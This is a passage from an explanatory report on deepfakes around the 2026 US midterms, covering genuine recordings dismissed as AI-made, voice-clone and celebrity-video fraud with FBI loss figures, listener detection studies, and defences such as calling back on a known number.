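The well-documented examples of real material that people called AI-made come from outside the midterm campaign:

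| When | What happened | Why it is not a midterm case |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Trump called a video of items thrown from the White House AI after his team had indicated it was real | Fourteen months before the vote, and not about a candidate |
| March 2026 | Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video amid doubts about what was real | Concerned the war with Iran |
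| Reported in September 2026 | A Sudanese public figure said an authentic recording of him was AI-made | Concerned Sudanese politics |

The White House case comes from an Associated Press report listed in *CivicBench* (2026), a study of AI-made political video. It is the case closest to American politics, and it shows that the president was willing to use the excuse, but not that anyone believed him.

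Netanyahu had to overcome public doubt about a video of himself instead of benefiting from that doubt, and the case does not involve a lie by him. It comes from a New York Times report cited in *Liar's dividend* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

In Sudan, most people who replied to the man's post rejected his claim, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026). They thought the recording had too many insider jokes and too much local jargon for AI to have made it. For now, ordinary listeners can use their knowledge of a speaker and a place to judge a recording, but this will become less reliable as AI tools improve.

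People doubted genuine videos before 2026. Ternovski and colleagues describe Trump supporters who suggested in January 2021 that the video of him conceding the election was a deepfake. They also describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the police officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

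The lack of similar cases in the midterms is some evidence against the most dramatic warnings. If a candidate in a close Senate race had dismissed a genuine, damaging recording as a deepfake, the claim would probably have attracted attention, because opponents and reporters would have looked for the original file and for witnesses.

Fact-checks and NewsGuard's tracker are weak evidence about whether ordinary voters doubt genuine material. They cover false claims that spread, so they might include a false claim that a real clip was fake if many people shared it. But they can't count the people who saw a real clip of a candidate, assumed it was AI-generated and scrolled on.

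## What do deepfakes do in fraud against consumers and businesses?

Criminals also steal money using the kinds of cloned voices and faces that can mislead voters. The warnings CBS News carried on October 29 were mainly about this fraud, and the experts were concerned that criminals could bombard people with realistic scams. One source of the warnings was Doppel, a company that sells protection against social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access instead of breaking into their computers).

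Kevin Tian, chief executive of Doppel, told Fortune in late 2025 that organisations were not ready for AI-generated deception and that he could hold a live, unscripted conversation with a deepfake of himself, according to Biometric Update. In its July 2026 guide, *A Campaign's Guide to Securing Social Media and Preventing Impersonation*, Doppel warned that attackers were targeting candidates and their staff directly, as well as trying to trick voters. Doppel knows the field, but it also sells its services to the organisations it warns.

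### How the main schemes work

To fake a call from a relative, a scammer clones the relative's voice from a short recording, perhaps from a video on social media. Jessica Barker of the security company Cygenta said that 12 seconds of audio, or even five, can be enough for a very convincing clone (Page, 2026, *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*). The scammer, posing as the relative, describes an emergency, asks for money at once and may beg the victim not to tell anyone.

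In some of these calls, the criminal plays a prepared message, which can fail if the victim asks an unexpected question. In others, software converts the criminal's speech into the relative's voice as he talks, so he can respond to questions and objections, according to Doppel's *What Is AI Voice Cloning?* (2026).

Investment scams often start with a deepfake video of a celebrity endorsing an investment. The video leads to a messaging group of supposed experts, who direct the victim to a trading site the criminals control. The site shows invented profits to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand "taxes" and fees, then disappear. Some victims later hear from a second set of scammers who offer to recover the money.

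*How to Protect Your Family From Deepfakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which scammers added a synthetic voice to real footage of Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, to promote a fake trading platform, AUFIRST, as a government "tax dividend". Australia's financial regulator issued a warning in August. Scams impersonating the 11 public figures on its list of the most impersonated, including Albanese, led to reported losses of A$7.4 million.

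Criminals use deepfakes to impersonate company executives. In the best-known case, in 2024, a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup joined a video call on which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake. The criminals had made the deepfakes from public footage of meetings and conferences. The worker sent them about $25 million in 15 transfers.

That case is unusual. Barker said criminals use cloned voices more often than video, which they tend to save for specific, high-value targets. Getting Better Foundation's *When Seeing Isn't Believing* reports that an attempt on the advertising company WPP failed after staff raised concerns, and that most fraud still relies on simpler emails.

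Attempts on large companies are common. In a survey of 297 senior security leaders by the research firm Gartner, 41% had seen at least one incident involving fake audio on a staff call in the previous 12 months (Heaton, 2026, *Stop training staff to spot the fake*). For video calls the figure was 36%. The survey counted incidents, so it does not show how many of these companies lost money. Some callers want access instead of a payment and use an employee's cloned voice to ask the help desk for a new password.

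### What the official loss figures record

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers just over a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of all losses.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share | Complaints mentioning AI |
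|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | 135 |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | 574 |
| Romance and false relatives | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 626 |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | 22,364 |

In a business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, sometimes with a phone call in a cloned voice. The AI-related losses from this crime were so small that one more case the size of Arup's would have raised them by more than 80%. Calls from scammers posing as relatives, probably the most familiar voice scam, accounted for only a little over $5 million. Investment scams made up 71% of the AI-related losses.

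People aged 60 and over lost the most per complaint. They filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but reported 39% of the losses, or $352 million.

In a separate count by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than the year before, according to Senate testimony by the lawyer Matthew Ferraro (2026). The FTC's figure for investment scams alone was $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Adding the two agencies' totals would count some victims twice. Both totals also miss many victims because fraud often goes unreported.

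The 4% share could understate or overstate deepfake fraud. It depends on victims mentioning AI in their complaints, and they are less likely to notice a cloned voice if it is convincing. But the category also includes scams in which criminals used chatbots to write their messages, and someone cheated by a fake "AI trading" service might mention AI even if the criminals used none.

The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the $8.65 billion lost to investment scams shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone cannot show this, because many of the other scams may not have used AI. The FBI says that cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, are mostly run by criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to carry them out. These groups have enough workers to defraud people without AI, though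 they may well use it too.

The FBI included AI in its annual figures for the first time that year, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so there is no trend to report yet.

Zohaib Ahmed (2026), in *The growing problem of knowing what's real*, puts the direct cost of more than 1,500 deepfake incidents in 2026 at $1.5 billion. The count comes from Resemble AI, the company he runs, which sells synthetic voices and tools for detecting them. The average is about $1 million an incident, compared with $40,000 for each AI-related complaint to the FBI, so the company's database probably captures large cases and misses most ordinary ones.

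### Can fewer than one in ten people recognise a fake voice?

CBS News cited a figure from Doppel that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. If this means that people catch fewer than one fake in ten, it is hard to believe, because someone guessing at random would catch half.

Listeners in published experiments do better than that:

| Study | Listeners | Share of fake voices recognised |
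|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, 2023 | 529 | 73% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2024 | – | About 60% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 71% |

The largest of these studies, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), collected 35,532 judgements of real voices and of fakes from 138 AI systems. Listeners recognised fakes about as well as in 2021, when the rate was 73%, according to ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026). The larger change was that listeners had become more suspicious of real voices.

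Mai, Bray and colleagues (*Warning*, 2023) tested people in English and Mandarin and found that hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand only slightly improved their ability to recognize them. According to Malinka (2024), most earlier research put recognition at 70% to 80%, but this figure gives an incomplete picture of the danger.

One reason voice clones fool people is that a victim has to judge who is speaking as well as whether the voice is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) that listeners took a clone and a real recording for the same person about 80% of the time. A parent who hears a child crying on the phone would probably do worse, because the parent isn't expecting a test.

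Doppel's figure may come from a quiz. Doppel's *Phish or Fact* plays five recordings of the company's own executives and asks whether each is real or cloned. Townsend (2025), in *Deepfake Defense*, introduced it in October 2025 together with an offer of a free trial of Doppel's training product. The quiz gives no overall results, so the connection is a guess. But five questions could easily produce a figure below 10% if Doppel counted only perfect scores:

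**chance of a perfect score = (share of single recordings judged correctly)⁵**

People who judge 60% of recordings correctly would get all five right 8% of the time. Even at 71%, only 18% would. If Doppel's figure counts only perfect scores, it is compatible with the experiments but misleading, because someone who gets four out of five right can often recognise a fake.

Some experts think people can no longer tell cloned voices from real ones. In December 2025, the computer scientist Siwei Lyu (2025) wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". Müller and Choong's results show that this was not yet true of AI voices in general, though their average covers 138 systems, and a few of those could still fool almost everyone. The difference hardly matters to a potential victim, because a person who catches 71% of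 fakes still misses more than one in four, and a single miss can cost a family its savings.

### Which defences work

People miss many fakes, so the best defence is one that works even when the victim notices nothing wrong. Someone who gets an urgent request for money can hang up and call the person back on a number they already have, not one given by the caller or a link in the message. A criminal can copy a voice and disguise the number they call from, but usually cannot answer the real person's phone.

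Gartner gave businesses similar advice. Heaton reports that its analyst Craig Porter wanted training to shift from teaching staff to "spot the fake" to making it normal to verify important requests. Mai and colleagues' results support this change, since examples helped their listeners only slightly. The evidence for calling back comes more from how these frauds work and from cases such as WPP's, where staff stopped to check, than from trials that measured how much money it saves. Still, if a request turns out to be genuine, staff have lost only the time it takes to make a phone call.

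Companies can require a second approver and a delay before money goes to a new account. Arup lost its money in 15 transfers, so a delay after the first might have saved most of it. Families can agree on a code word, which helps when the relative's phone is off. A code word is less reliable than calling back, because a frightened person may forget to ask for it or accept an excuse.

Neither measure helps much against a celebrity investment scam, since the victim has no phone number for Albanese. A better check is to look up the company in the financial regulator's register, without following a link from the advertisement. Warnings can also help after someone has started to pay. In Operation Level Up, the FBI finds people caught in ongoing cryptocurrency scams and tells them they are being defrauded. It estimates that this has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, though it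 has to guess how much the victims would otherwise have sent.

An FBI team tries to freeze fraudulent transfers, which works best when victims report them quickly. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to reverse, and complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses.

### How fraud differs from election deception

Fraudsters and political deceivers use the same tools and often impersonate the same people. In 2025, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted a senator and a governor by text, voicemail and the Signal messaging app, according to Alabama Daily News. Someone else impersonated Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. A security executive suggested that such impersonators aim to extract secrets or get into an email account, which is closer to business fraud than to propaganda.

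Fraud and disinformation also share websites and advertising systems. A fake donation page imitates a campaign to take supporters' money, and a cloned news site can spread a false story by imitating a real outlet. The security company Check Point found more than 5,000 new election-themed websites in 2026 and described both kinds of operation, according to TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026). An election theme does not prove that a site is malicious, though the headline calls all of them malicious. In January, about 2,957 newly registered web addresses contained the word "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026), and some surely belonged to real campaigns and civic groups.

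The biggest difference between fraud and election disinformation is that fraud can succeed by deceiving very few people. The average AI-related investment complaint to the FBI involved a loss of about $145,000, so a scam advertisement that reaches a million people can make a large profit by deceiving one of them. A false accusation that reaches a million voters and changes one vote would almost never affect an election's result. Cheap deepfakes are therefore more useful to fraudsters than to people trying to sway an election.

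Fraudsters also learn quickly which scripts work, because they can see whether victims send money, and they can drop the ones that fail. People running an influence operation can count views and reposts, but they never learn how their audience voted. Investigators can also trace the results of fraud more easily, because a bank transfer has an amount, a date and a recipient, while no record links a changed vote to a video.

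Election deception is more visible than fraud, however. A scam call may have only one listener, so nobody else can correct it before the money is gone. A political deepfake has to spread in public to have much effect, which gives fact-checkers and the candidate a chance to respond.

A deepfake is harder for a voter to check than for a parent, who can call a daughter and learn at once that she is safe. A voter who sees a video of a candidate has nobody to call who could settle whether it is real. The candidate may deny it, but a guilty candidate would probably do the same.
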